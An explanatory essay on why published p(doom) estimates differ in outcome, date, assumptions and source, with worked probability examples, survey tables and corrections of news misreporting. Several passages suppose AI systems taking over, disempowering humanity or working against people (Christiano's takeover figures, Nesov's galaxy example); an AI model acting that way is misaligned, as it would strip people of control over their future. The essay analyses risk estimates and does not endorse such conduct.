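# Why published p(doom) figures are often not comparable

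## What does a person claim when they state a p(doom)?

P(doom) is shorthand for the probability that artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe for humanity. People state it as a single percentage and often leave the catastrophe undefined. Published figures range from less than 0.01% to more than 99.9%.

The term comes from LessWrong, an online forum whose members like to put numbers on their beliefs. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have used it first, in a comment there in May 2009, and it remained jargon within that community for more than a decade. It reached the general public in 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 that March. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, began to warn about where the technology was heading, and reporters started asking people in the field for their p(doom).

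### A degree of belief

A p(doom) is a credence, meaning how strongly a person believes something, expressed as a probability. An insurer can count houses and fires to find that one house in a thousand burns down each year, but there are no past AI catastrophes to count. One way to give the number a meaning is to imagine an urn of 100 balls, ten of them red. Someone whose credence in an event is 10% is exactly as confident that the event will happen as that a blind draw will produce a red ball. If they think the event is more likely than that, their credence is above 10%, and one could add red balls until they found the two equally likely.

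Credences are personal, but each person's credences must be consistent with each other. The probabilities a person gives to an event happening and not happening must add up to 100%, and a narrow event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it. For example, anyone who gives 10% to everybody dying has to give at least 10% to most people dying. Two people can follow these rules, look at the same evidence, and still reach 2% and 40%.

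Heidy Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the AI industry. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, she objects that scientific claims have to be open to disproof and contrasts them with religious arguments. She is largely right about a single p(doom). Suppose one person gives extinction by 2036 a 10% chance and another gives it 1%. If humanity is still here in 2036, the first will have put 90% on what happened and the second 99%. The ratio of those probabilities is 0.91, which is almost no evidence for either forecaster over the other. If humanity is extinct, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. People can check predictions about the steps along the way, such as whether AI systems take over the work of AI researchers by a given year, and a forecaster who keeps getting those wrong has a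 reason to revise the final figure too.

Some people who give these numbers don't claim much precision for them. Hinton once told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making a "wild guess", as reported in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a 10% p(doom) inside an AI lab can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while people outside hear it as they would a one-in-ten chance that their plane will crash. The outsiders' reading is reasonable if the speaker means 10% literally, since a passenger who really believed a crash was 10% likely should stay off the plane, even without crash statistics. But "10%" can also loosely mean "I can't rule it out, and the chance isn't tiny", and the number alone doesn't show which the speaker meant.

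### The four blanks

Written out in full, a p(doom) has this form:

**P(D by T | C)**

Read it as "the probability of D by T, given C". D is the outcome. T is the date by which it must have happened to count. C is whatever the speaker assumes to be true. The vertical bar marks a conditional probability, the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true, and its definition is

P(D | C) = P(D and C) / P(C).

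The fourth blank, which is not part of the formula, is the source of the number. It could be one person's credence, a survey average or the result of a calculation.

Assumptions cause the most confusion when speakers leave them out, because one person can consistently hold two quite different figures. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human minds, arrives by 2036. She thinks that if it does, there is a 20% chance it kills everyone by that date, and she sees no other way for AI to cause extinction. Her probability of extinction by 2036 is 20% if she assumes superintelligence arrives by then, and 10% (0.5 × 0.2) if she assumes nothing. She could honestly give either figure as her p(doom).

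A p(doom) of 20%, stated without further detail, could mean a 20% chance that every human will be dead by 2030, or that people will at some point lose control of their future if companies build advanced AI and nobody regulates it. Axios, for example, reported that Elon Musk "has put the risk as high as 20%" without specifying the outcome, time frame or conditions. The same passage listed a 25% figure from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, for things going "really, really badly". Some speakers use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include futures that people survive, so the word alone doesn't identify the outcome.

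### Four statements from September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first large stage of building a language model. In a thread on X that drew over 110 million views, he explained his decision and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's team working on getting AI systems to act as people intend, Alignment Science, publicly agreed with Coxon and wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports the core of both posts. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also reports a post by their colleague Samuel Marks, who leads research on how people can supervise AI systems more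 capable than themselves. The next day the BBC's *Newsnight* asked Hinton about the 10%.

| Speaker | Number | Outcome (D) | Date (T) | Assumptions (C) | Whose belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | none | AI kills "us all" | end of the decade | none stated | "the people building AI", as Coxon describes them |
| Hubinger | above 10% | AI kills all humans | within the next decade, so by about September 2036 | none stated | his own |
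| Marks | none | human extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" | possibly "in the next few years" | none stated | "AI developers", as Marks describes them |
| Hinton | 10%, as "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans (from the question) | within a decade (from the question) | none stated | his view of someone else's figure |

Of the four, only Hubinger's is a complete, or nearly complete, p(doom). His outcome is strict enough that a future in which AI kills most people, or takes control and leaves them alive, would not count towards his 10%. The ">" makes the figure a floor, so someone who believed 12% and someone who believed 60% could both have written that sentence. He also separated his view from his employer's, though in a way that is easy to miss, by using "we" for the statement that AI *could* kill everyone and "I personally" for the number. Financial Express stated explicitly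 that the figure is his own assessment and that Anthropic has issued no such forecast.

Hubinger's assumptions are harder to identify. In a follow-up post, reproduced in Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, he wrote that he thought the risk from present models was low and that his worry was "superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement", that is, from AI systems that build better AI systems. His 10% probably already allows for the possibility that superintelligence doesn't arrive in time, because he attached a date to the number and no "if". If he thinks superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving within the decade and sees no other route to extinction, this reading implies a risk of more than 20% once superintelligence exists. If the 10% is instead conditional on superintelligence, his overall figure could be as low as 5%. He also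 wrote that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", but that describes the situation in September 2026, and readers can't tell from it how likely he thinks a plan is by 2030 or whether his figure allows for governments stepping in.

Hinton's remark is harder to interpret because the presenter Victoria Derbyshire supplied the outcome and the date, both of which she took from Hubinger. According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, she asked if he would put the odds of AI wiping out humanity, perhaps within ten years, at more than one in ten. Hinton replied that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate to me", and that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". He also thought it would be very foolish to put the risk as low as 1%. When Derbyshire repeated the claim back to him, she left out the date, he said "Yes", and *Newsnight*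 posted that exchange on X, as NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) shows.

Hinton does seem to have accepted the ten-year timeframe. The Chinese news portal 凤凰网 reports in *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026) that he used to expect the danger in 30 to 50 years, later in 10 to 20, and now in perhaps ten or fewer. But calling a 10% estimate "not unreasonable" is a weaker claim than giving 10% as his own, since someone whose credence was 5% or 30% could say the same. According to Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, he had earlier given 10% to 20% for AI taking over and called that a wild guess, so it would be a mistake to list "10%, September 2026" as his new p(doom).

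### What the retelling changed

News sites were rewriting these statements within a day, and several changed part of the claim. The clearest example is Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, on a site called Auton AI News. Coxon had given no number. The headline attributes Hubinger's figure to Coxon, changes it from ">10%" to "10%", and combines it with Coxon's date. The article itself correctly names Hubinger as the source and gives the period as "the next decade".

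Moving the date from 2036 to 2030 makes the claim much stronger. Anyone who gives extinction by 2030 a 10% chance must give extinction by 2036 at least 10%, since everything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2036. The reverse does not follow, so Hubinger could put the risk before the end of 2030 at 1% without contradicting his post. The headline also attributes the stronger claim to a man who made neither claim.

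More careful sources make the same slip. The editors' summary above the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* says that "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" estimate a more than 10% chance that advanced AI wipes out humanity "this decade". The article itself attributes the estimate to Hubinger alone and gives the period as "the next decade", which ends about six years later.

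Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, for the San Francisco site SFist, added a condition to Hubinger's estimate. Her opening sentence has him saying that there is a 10% chance AI could kill all humans "in the future — without proper safeguards", but he had written nothing about safeguards in connection with the number. The addition turns an overall probability into a conditional one, though a sensible person might suppose it was what he meant. Taken literally, it also implies a lower overall risk. For example, if proper safeguards would remove the danger and there is an even chance of getting them, a 10% risk without them is a 5% risk overall. Maxwell embeds the original post further down, where readers can see the difference.

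Others changed the speaker. 凤凰网 attributed the "more than 10%" to Coxon and wrongly described him as a leading safety researcher. *Shut It Down* (2026), from South Africa's Briefly News, kept Hubinger's name but called him a former Anthropic researcher, apparently confusing him with Coxon. The error is small, but it affects how much weight a reader gives the number, because a warning from someone who still runs a safety team at the company is different evidence from a warning by someone who has just left. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* paraphrases Hinton as asserting the 10% outright, although the quotation that follows, "It doesn't seem unreasonable to me", keeps his hedge.

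p(doom) figures that are reported together can refer to different outcomes and conditions. International Business Times listed Hinton's 10%, Hubinger's above 10%, Amodei's 10–25% and the near-certainty of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as "different numbers on the same claim", namely that the default trajectory is not safe. All four would presumably agree with that claim, but their percentages refer to other things. Amodei's range is for civilizational catastrophe, with no date given, while Yudkowsky's near-certainty is about what follows if somebody builds superhuman AI with present methods.

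Identical figures are misleading in the same way. After Hinton's 10%, NDTV introduced another figure as less alarming, but it was also 10%. It came from a report by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, for which more than 270 experts estimated the chance of AI causing over a million deaths, or over $100 billion in losses, within five years if nobody adds further safeguards. The outcome, the date, the assumption and the source all differ from Hubinger's. An expert on that panel could consistently accept both figures, since Hubinger's covers a decade, which leaves about five more years for his outcome to occur.

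## Which outcomes count as doom?

Evan Hubinger's figure counts only futures in which AI kills every human. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), others also count the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. PauseAI, a group that campaigns against the race to build more powerful AI, warns in its *List of p(doom) values* that the people listed don't all use the same definition. The group's examples of doom include a new biological weapon that kills a large part of the population, and social collapse after a cyberattack.

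### Four classes of outcome

Nearly everything that people file under "doom" falls into one of four classes.

| Outcome | Are people alive afterwards? | Can humanity recover? | Is it an existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No, though some surveys allow a few thousand survivors | No | Yes |
| Permanent disempowerment | Yes, perhaps billions, but they have lost control of their future for good | No | Yes |
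| Other permanently bad futures, such as a worldwide dictatorship that never ends | Yes | No | Yes |
| Global catastrophe, meaning mass death or collapse on a world scale | Yes | Yes | No |

Existential catastrophe is the umbrella term for the top three rows. It goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or to curtail its potential permanently and drastically. If each future goes into the row that describes where it ends up (so that a world in which people lose control in 2040 and die out in 2070 counts as extinction), the three rows don't overlap and their probabilities add:

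P(existential catastrophe) = P(extinction) + P(permanent disempowerment) + P(other permanently bad future).

Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, so a person's figure for extinction can't exceed their figure for existential catastrophe if the date and assumptions are the same. No such rule connects either figure to one for global catastrophe. A pandemic that kills three billion people is a global catastrophe but not an existential one if the survivors rebuild. An AI takeover would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

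Suppose someone gives 3% to extinction, 12% to permanent disempowerment, 5% to other permanently bad futures, and 10% to a global catastrophe from which humanity recovers. With these same beliefs, her p(doom) is 3% if the term means extinction, 15% if it also covers disempowerment, 20% if it means existential catastrophe, and 30% if it includes recoverable catastrophes too. If an interviewer asks instead for the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity, none of these four numbers is the answer, because only some of the disempowerment futures would involve killing on that scale.

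### Paul Christiano's 22%, 20% and 46%

Paul Christiano worked on AI safety at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center and later headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. In April 2023, after people misinterpreted numbers he had quoted on a podcast, he published a post, "My views on 'doom'", that gave a separate figure for each version of the question. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reproduces all of these figures.

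Paul Christiano put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%. Of that, 15 points were for AI systems that humans build, and 7 were for a later takeover by smarter systems that those AIs build. He gave a 20% probability that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of "powerful AI", meaning AI that makes human labor obsolete. Takeover accounted for 11 of those points, and other causes, such as more destructive war or terrorism, accounted for 9. He gave a 46% probability that humanity has "somehow irreversibly messed up our future" within the same ten years. That is the sum of 22% for takeover, 9% for mass death without a takeover, and 15% for spoiling the future in some other way, such as creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments.

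The three headline figures overlap, so adding them would be a mistake. A little subtraction turns them into four separate outcomes:

| | Most humans die within ten years | Most humans survive the ten years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over | 11% | 11% | 22% |
| AI doesn't take over, but the future is spoiled anyway | 9% | 15% | 24% |
| Total | 20% | 26% | 46% |

(The upper right cell assumes that any takeover happens within the ten years. Christiano told a reader that almost all of his takeover probability falls within that period.) More than half of his 46% therefore consists of futures in which most people are still alive.

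None of these is a figure for extinction, although readers often take the 20% that way. Christiano explained in a reply that by "most" he meant more than half of humanity, so his extinction figure over that period must be 20% or lower, and he didn't say how much lower. He also conceded that the 9% was imprecise because he had treated mass death without a takeover as roughly equivalent to extinction. A war that killed 60% of humanity but left the survivors able to rebuild would be a global catastrophe but wouldn't count toward the 46%.

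Lists of p(doom) figures usually give one number per person. A widely read online table gives Christiano 50% and puts the rest in a footnote. But Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023), written about six weeks before Christiano's own post, puts him at 10–20%, in a list that follows a mention of the risk of human extinction. A reader comparing the two lists would conclude that his estimate had roughly tripled that spring.

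Paul Christiano may have become more worried over time, but his earlier and later estimates can't establish it because they measure different things. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, he gave a range of 10–20% for the "hit to human potential in expectation". This is an expected loss, calculated by multiplying the probability of each outcome by the share of the future's value it destroys, then adding the results. A 20% chance of losing everything and a 40% chance of losing half both come to an expected loss of 20%, so someone with that expected loss could have a p(doom) of 20%, or of 40% if losing half counts as doom. Christiano said the worst failure of alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) would mean a drop close to 100%, though not quite as bad as a barren Earth.

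A list kept by AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, avoids the problem by stating the outcome next to every number. Its 2019 entry for Christiano is 10% for the expected loss in the future's value from failing to align AI. It lists the philosopher Toby Ord at 10% for an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120, and Eliezer Yudkowsky at close to 100% for AI "killing literally everyone". Readers can therefore see that the two 10% figures estimate different things.

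People disagree about how likely doom is to mean extinction. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave his p(doom) on the podcast *Doom Debates* as about 12%, and put at least 9% on extinction by 2050. Extinction thus makes up three quarters or more of his total, but at most 43% of Christiano's (20 of 46 percentage points). Buterin looks about a quarter as worried as Christiano if we compare their totals. The gap is much smaller for extinction alone, at least 9% against at most 20%, and could disappear, although their dates differ.

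Some people expect comprehensive disempowerment to lead eventually to human extinction, a view that appears in the post *Concrete reasons for hope about AI*. Someone who believes this will give nearly the same probability for extinction by a distant date as for disempowerment. By contrast, *Quick polls on AGI doom*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked separately about disempowerment "without mass loss of life".

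### "Really, really badly"

Dario Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization at 10–25%, without specifying any deaths. In September 2025 he gave a 25% chance, the top of that range, to the vaguer outcome that things go "really, really badly", a phrase quoted in the headline of Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025).

Neither phrase refers to only one of the four classes. A world war from which humanity recovers after fifty years, a permanent dictatorship and the death of everyone would surely all be catastrophes on the scale of civilization. Amodei's wording is therefore compatible with a probability of extinction anywhere from close to zero to the full 25%.

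Journalists have tended to describe the outcome in Amodei's 25% estimate more narrowly than he did. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* calls it a "society-ending disaster". When Axios argued in September 2026 that influential people had shared Hubinger's position for years, it listed Amodei's 25% alongside Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20%, which it gave as a figure for extinction. Amodei clearly thinks the danger is serious, so the comparison fairly reflects his attitude. But the numbers would support it only if more than 10 percentage points of his 25% were for extinction, and he hasn't said that they are.

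### Outcomes that someone could check

The Forecasting Research Institute collects predictions from subject experts and from superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. It has to define each event precisely enough that someone could, in principle, later check whether it happened. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the institute's Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. For each source of risk, participants forecast both catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and extinction, defined as the human population falling below 5,000.

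These definitions don't exactly match the four classes. The 10% threshold covers global catastrophes, but also any extinction or violent takeover that happens quickly enough. Neither definition covers a takeover that leaves people alive. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who worked on the tournament, described both extinction and the loss of 10% of humanity as types of "existential catastrophe". In Bostrom's sense of the term, only extinction is certain to qualify, since humanity could recover from losing a tenth of its members.

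The answers varied greatly with the choice of event. The median AI expert in the tournament gave 12% to an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 and 3% to AI-caused extinction. For 2030, the median superforecaster gave 0.01% to the catastrophe and 0.0001% to extinction, a hundredfold difference. PauseAI lists the experts' 3% as "AI x-risk" (existential risk), which suggests that it includes permanent disempowerment. The question didn't cover disempowerment, so an expert who expected AI to take over but keep people alive could have answered 0%.

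The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports how a newer panel answered the catastrophe question between 19 May and 10 June 2026. A catastrophe again meant AI directly causing the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The report gives the experts' medians for two scenarios, slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. Insider.gr, a Greek news site drawing on a Bloomberg article, gives medians without specifying a scenario. The table lists these medians beside the tournament's.

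| Median probability that AI kills more than 10% of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

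The experts' figure for 2100 fell from 12% to 5% between the two projects, but the projects had different participants, so this is weak evidence that any individual expert became less worried. The superforecasters' figures for 2050 and 2100 barely changed. Their figure for 2030 rose tenfold, even though fewer than five years remained by the time of the second project.

These numbers are all much smaller than a p(doom) of 10% or 20%, partly because they are forecasts of an enormous number of deaths in a short time. The same 2026 panel also forecast a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave that event a 62% chance, compared with 2% for the death of a tenth of humanity by the same date. Superforecasters gave the larger event a lower probability than the experts did, but gave the smaller one a higher probability,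 70%.

A checkable definition can leave outcomes out, as a smaller project by the institute shows. The project asked 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to look for the sources of their disagreement. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the "concerned" group gave an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 a 20% chance, and the skeptics gave it 0.12%. Existential catastrophe meant extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which either the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) for at least a million years or the population stays below one million for that long.

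A commenter on the study objected that this definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from AI. In the takeovers he found most likely, the economy grows enormously because AI systems run it. They keep at least some humans alive and perhaps give them a tiny fraction of all resources, enough to support a very large population. Neither threshold is met, even though humans have lost control of nearly everything. Someone who shared his view and answered 5% to the institute's question would have to answer about 20% if asked about existential catastrophe from AI takeover in general.

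The researchers largely accepted the point. They had wanted a definition closer to Ord's, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, but couldn't find satisfactory criteria for deciding whether that had happened. The concerned participants who advised them thought extinction and collapse would capture enough of the risk. The researchers also asked when AI would displace humans, and acknowledged that the question's wording would also count a future in which people choose to defer to AI advisers.

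Both groups also estimated the probability that more than 60% of humanity would die within a five-year period before 2100. The concerned group's median was 32% and the skeptics' was 1%, a factor of 32, compared with a factor of more than 160 for existential catastrophe. The disagreement about mass death is still very large, but the smaller gap suggests that part of the 160-fold difference comes from how the outcome was defined.

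### What a low p(doom) can leave out

Vladimir Nesov has argued on LessWrong that listeners may learn very little from a low p(doom) about whether the speaker expects humanity to keep control of its future. In his example, AI systems take nearly all of the roughly four billion galaxies that a civilization starting from Earth could reach, and leave humanity the Solar System. Many people wouldn't call that doom, but it is plausibly an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, because humanity has permanently lost almost everything it could have had.

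Nesov says a p(doom) of 20% is compatible with a 90–98% probability of existential catastrophe. A person could give 20% to extinction and similar horrors, 75% to a comfortable but powerless existence, and only 5% to a future that humans direct. A listener could take "My p(doom) is 20%" to mean an 80% chance that things turn out fine, which this person doesn't believe. Nesov suspects that a low p(doom), which is fairly easy to defend, often stands in for the much bolder claim that existential catastrophe is unlikely. He cites Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, who gave his "x-risk" as 0–10%. Nesov thinks that is quite an unusual claim if Mann meant the term as Bostrom defined it. He also objects that some people who publicly give a very high p(doom) are including moderate disempowerment, and expect extinction with a probability of only about 50%.

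The most common reply was that this stretches the word too far. Several commenters said that people judge the future against what they have now, which doesn't include other galaxies. They found it absurd to put losing access to those galaxies in the same category as the violent death of everyone alive. One argued that "existential" suggests a threat to existence, and that Bostrom had named the category badly. These may be good reasons to care less about some existential catastrophes than others, and not to count those as "doom". But they don't affect Nesov's logical point, because a listener who hears "20%" still doesn't know what the speaker expects in the other 80%.

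Another objection is that humanity is very unlikely to survive if AI takes most of the universe. An AI that took that much and still respected humanity's boundaries would be "threading an incredibly fine needle", as one commenter put it. If that is right, extinction and existential catastrophe have nearly the same probability, and the ambiguity matters little. Another reader suggested that AI might spare people, as humans have spared most other species, but the reply was that humans have exterminated or enslaved other species as far as their power allowed. Nesov answers that most species now dying out would take a lot of resources to preserve, whereas a superintelligence could keep humans alive with almost none. Handing over the reachable universe would mean giving up a great deal, so an AI with even slight human-like scruples might well keep humans alive but refuse to hand it over. The more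 likely this outcome is, the more existential risk a low p(doom) leaves out if it counts only extinction.

People can also disagree about where an existential catastrophe begins. Bostrom defined it in terms of intelligent life originating on Earth, and one reply pointed out that AI systems built by humans would qualify. If their values were decent, a galaxy full of them might not count as a loss. Another commenter noted that a future with 99% of its possible value gone could still be astonishingly good, and so counted only losses above 99.999%. Someone who draws the line there and someone who draws it at 50% could agree about everything that will happen and still give very different probabilities. A person who counts the death of a tenth of humanity as doom may even have a p(doom) higher than their probability of existential catastrophe.

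Nesov's 90–98% is compatible with a 20% p(doom), but it is not evidence that people who say 20% also believe it, and many of them probably don't. He suggests that people state their probability of permanent disempowerment alongside whatever other number they give. This adds little if someone gives a 95% probability of extinction, which leaves at most 5% for everything else, or a 1% probability of existential catastrophe, which puts extinction at 1% or below.

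### "Extinction or similar"

Some surveys ask about two of the classes in a single question. AI Impacts' repeated surveys of AI researchers, for example, include a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Katja Grace, who led the surveys, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she and her colleagues made the wording broader than extinction because they were interested in any scenario that is effectively the end of humanity, whether or not everyone is dead.

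One of the survey's main limitations, she writes, is that it isn't clear how much of the probability participants give is for literal extinction. There is some evidence that the share is low, because some respondents wrote in risks other than extinction, and AI researchers commonly seem more worried about other things. The median answer in 2023 was 5% or 10%, depending on the version of the question. A respondent could have answered 5% whether they put the probability of extinction at 4% or 0.1%.

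Grace thinks wording that combines extinction with "permanent and severe human disempowerment" is fine for many purposes. A government deciding whether the danger deserves attention may not need to separate extinction from something equally final. But she warns against shortening the phrase to "risk of extinction", because "extinction" may bring to mind different causes from disempowerment. The shortened version could therefore mislead people about what the researchers fear as well as how likely they think it is. A headline about AI killing everyone might make readers think of engineered viruses, when some of the researchers behind the number were thinking of humans gradually losing influence.

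### AI as agent, weapon or contributing cause

Two people can agree on the outcome and still count different events if they disagree about what role AI must play in causing it. Axios describes two broad paths to disaster, one in which people use extremely powerful AI as a weapon and another in which they lose control of it. PauseAI's examples also include a nuclear war that AI brings about, where AI is one cause in a longer sequence.

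In a 2019 interview, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah was about 90% confident that things would go well. In a discussion of *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, he pointed out that everything he had said in the interview, including the 90%, concerned only "adversarial optimization against humans", meaning AI systems working against people, and not disasters that people cause with AI. AI Impacts, whose list is more careful than most, records the other 10% as the chance that things with AI "do not go well". That wording implies that Shah gave a combined chance of only 10% to all the ways AI could turn out badly, which is a much more optimistic view than the one he expressed.

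The choice of outcomes can make a large difference even within one person's beliefs. A writer on AI risk who defines p(doom) as the odds that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone puts it at 2.6%. The same writer gives about 8% to people using AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. If the two don't overlap, the total is a little over 10%, about four times the stated p(doom). Similarly, Christiano's 46% includes 22 points for AI takeover and 24 for things like wars, terrorism and bad decisions during a period of very fast technological change. One of his readers suggested that most of the 46% wasn't really risk "from AI" as he saw it.

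AI Impacts also varied the cause in its survey questions. One version covers extinction or disempowerment caused by "future AI advances", which includes misuse. Another covers the same outcomes caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", which excludes cases where an AI kills people on its owner's orders.

In its 2026 question, the Forecasting Research Institute counted only catastrophes directly caused by AI, and it asked separately about catastrophes from any cause. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 10% from AI and 15% from all causes. The institute also calculated how much of each respondent's total risk came from AI. The median share was about two thirds if progress is rapid and roughly 30% if it is slow.

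Forecasters who gave AI a large share of the risk argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a disaster without it is hard to imagine. Those who gave it a small share treated the main non-AI dangers as substantial separate risks. One participant quoted by Insider.gr thought the most plausible routes to deaths on this scale would involve human decisions, even if AI played a supporting role. If terrorists released an engineered virus that an AI system had helped design, one forecaster might attribute the deaths to AI and another to bioterrorism. They could agree on the probability of the attack and report the same total risk, but give different figures for AI.

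## By what date must it happen?

Two people can agree on the outcome, and on what role AI has to play in it, and still give different figures because they have different dates in mind. A later date can only raise a probability or leave it level, so for any outcome D,

P(D by 2036) ≤ P(D by 2050) ≤ P(D by 2100) ≤ P(D ever).

Someone who states a p(doom) of 10% without a date may mean 10% by 2036, in which case their figure for all time could be much higher, or 10% over the whole future, with almost none of that risk in the next ten years. The podcaster Lex Fridman reportedly means the chance that AI kills everyone at any point in the future, while many online discussions are about the next ten years or less.

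### Converting a figure from one date to another

To turn a figure for one date into a figure for another, a reader has to assume something about how the risk is spread over time. The simplest assumption is a constant hazard, meaning that the chance of catastrophe in each period, if it hasn't happened already, is always the same. Call that chance p. The chance of getting through one period is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n periods in a row is (1 − p)^n. The probability that the catastrophe happens somewhere in those n periods is therefore

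P = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

There are 7.4 decades between 2026 and 2100, so a risk of 10% per decade becomes 1 − 0.9^7.4, or about 54%, by 2100. (Multiplying 10% by 7.4 gives 74%, which is too high because it ignores the chance that the catastrophe happened in an earlier decade.) In the other direction, a total risk P over n decades converts to a risk of 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n) per decade. A risk of 25% by 2100 is therefore 1 − 0.75^(1/7.4), or about 3.8% per decade. So at a constant hazard, a person who says "10% per decade" is much more pessimistic than one who says "25% by 2100", although the second number is larger.

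A constant hazard is a reasonable assumption for asteroid impacts, which are about as likely in one decade as in the next. It is harder to defend for AI. The systems that people worry about most don't exist yet, and the danger may be greatest in the first years after someone builds them. If humanity gets through those years with AI that does what people want, the risk could fall almost to zero. On this view, if the risk this decade is 10%, the total risk by 2100 may still be about 10%.

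The table compares three invented forecasters.

| | By 2036 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna: 10% per decade, constant | 10% | 22% | 54% |
| Ben: 10% this decade, then almost nothing | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Clara: 3.8% per decade, constant | 3.8% | 9% | 25% |

Anna and Ben give the same probability of doom by 2036, but their probabilities for 2100 differ by 44 percentage points. Ben is more worried than Clara about 2036 but less worried about 2100, so which of them is "more of a doomer" depends on the date. Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within the next decade is consistent with both Anna's and Ben's estimates. His worry about self-improving AI suggests a danger with a definite beginning, but he hasn't said how much risk he sees after 2036.

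A hazard that changes over time needs a longer formula, in which p₁ is the risk in the first period, p₂ the risk in the second if humanity survives the first, and so on:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Ben's hazard, 10% followed by zeros, is simpler than most people's would be. A hazard like his is most plausible if AI improves very quickly once it reaches human level and one system gains a decisive advantage over everyone else, because the outcome would then be settled within a few years. Many researchers now also worry about slower routes to disaster, which would keep the hazard above zero for longer.

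Uncertainty about when advanced AI will arrive also spreads the risk over a longer period, even for someone who thinks the dangerous period will be short. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*. In January 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would arrive by 2027 and a 90% chance that it would arrive by 2195. Lifland's corresponding years were 2028 and 2165. Each therefore gave more than a 10% chance that superintelligence would arrive after 2100 or never, and a figure "by 2100" would exclude any catastrophe caused by superintelligence that arrived after that date.

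### The Summit on Existential Security survey

Fifty-nine attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field of existential risk, agreed to publish their answers to a survey from that February. One question was "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The median answer was 25% and the mean 34%. The mean is higher because some respondents gave very high answers, nine of them 70% or more. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

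The organizers also asked for the year by which respondents saw a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI). They defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not employers had adopted it. The median answer was 2033. Only 48 people gave a year for a 25% chance, and their median was 2030.

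At a constant hazard, the median answer of 25% by 2100 is 3.8% per decade, and the mean of 34% is about 5.5%. Even the 75th-percentile answer of 50% is just under 9% per decade. If Hubinger's 10% is a constant rate per decade, it would put him above three quarters of the people at a meeting devoted to existential risk, although his figure covers only extinction and theirs also covers disempowerment. If he sees little risk beyond that 10%, he could be less worried than most of them.

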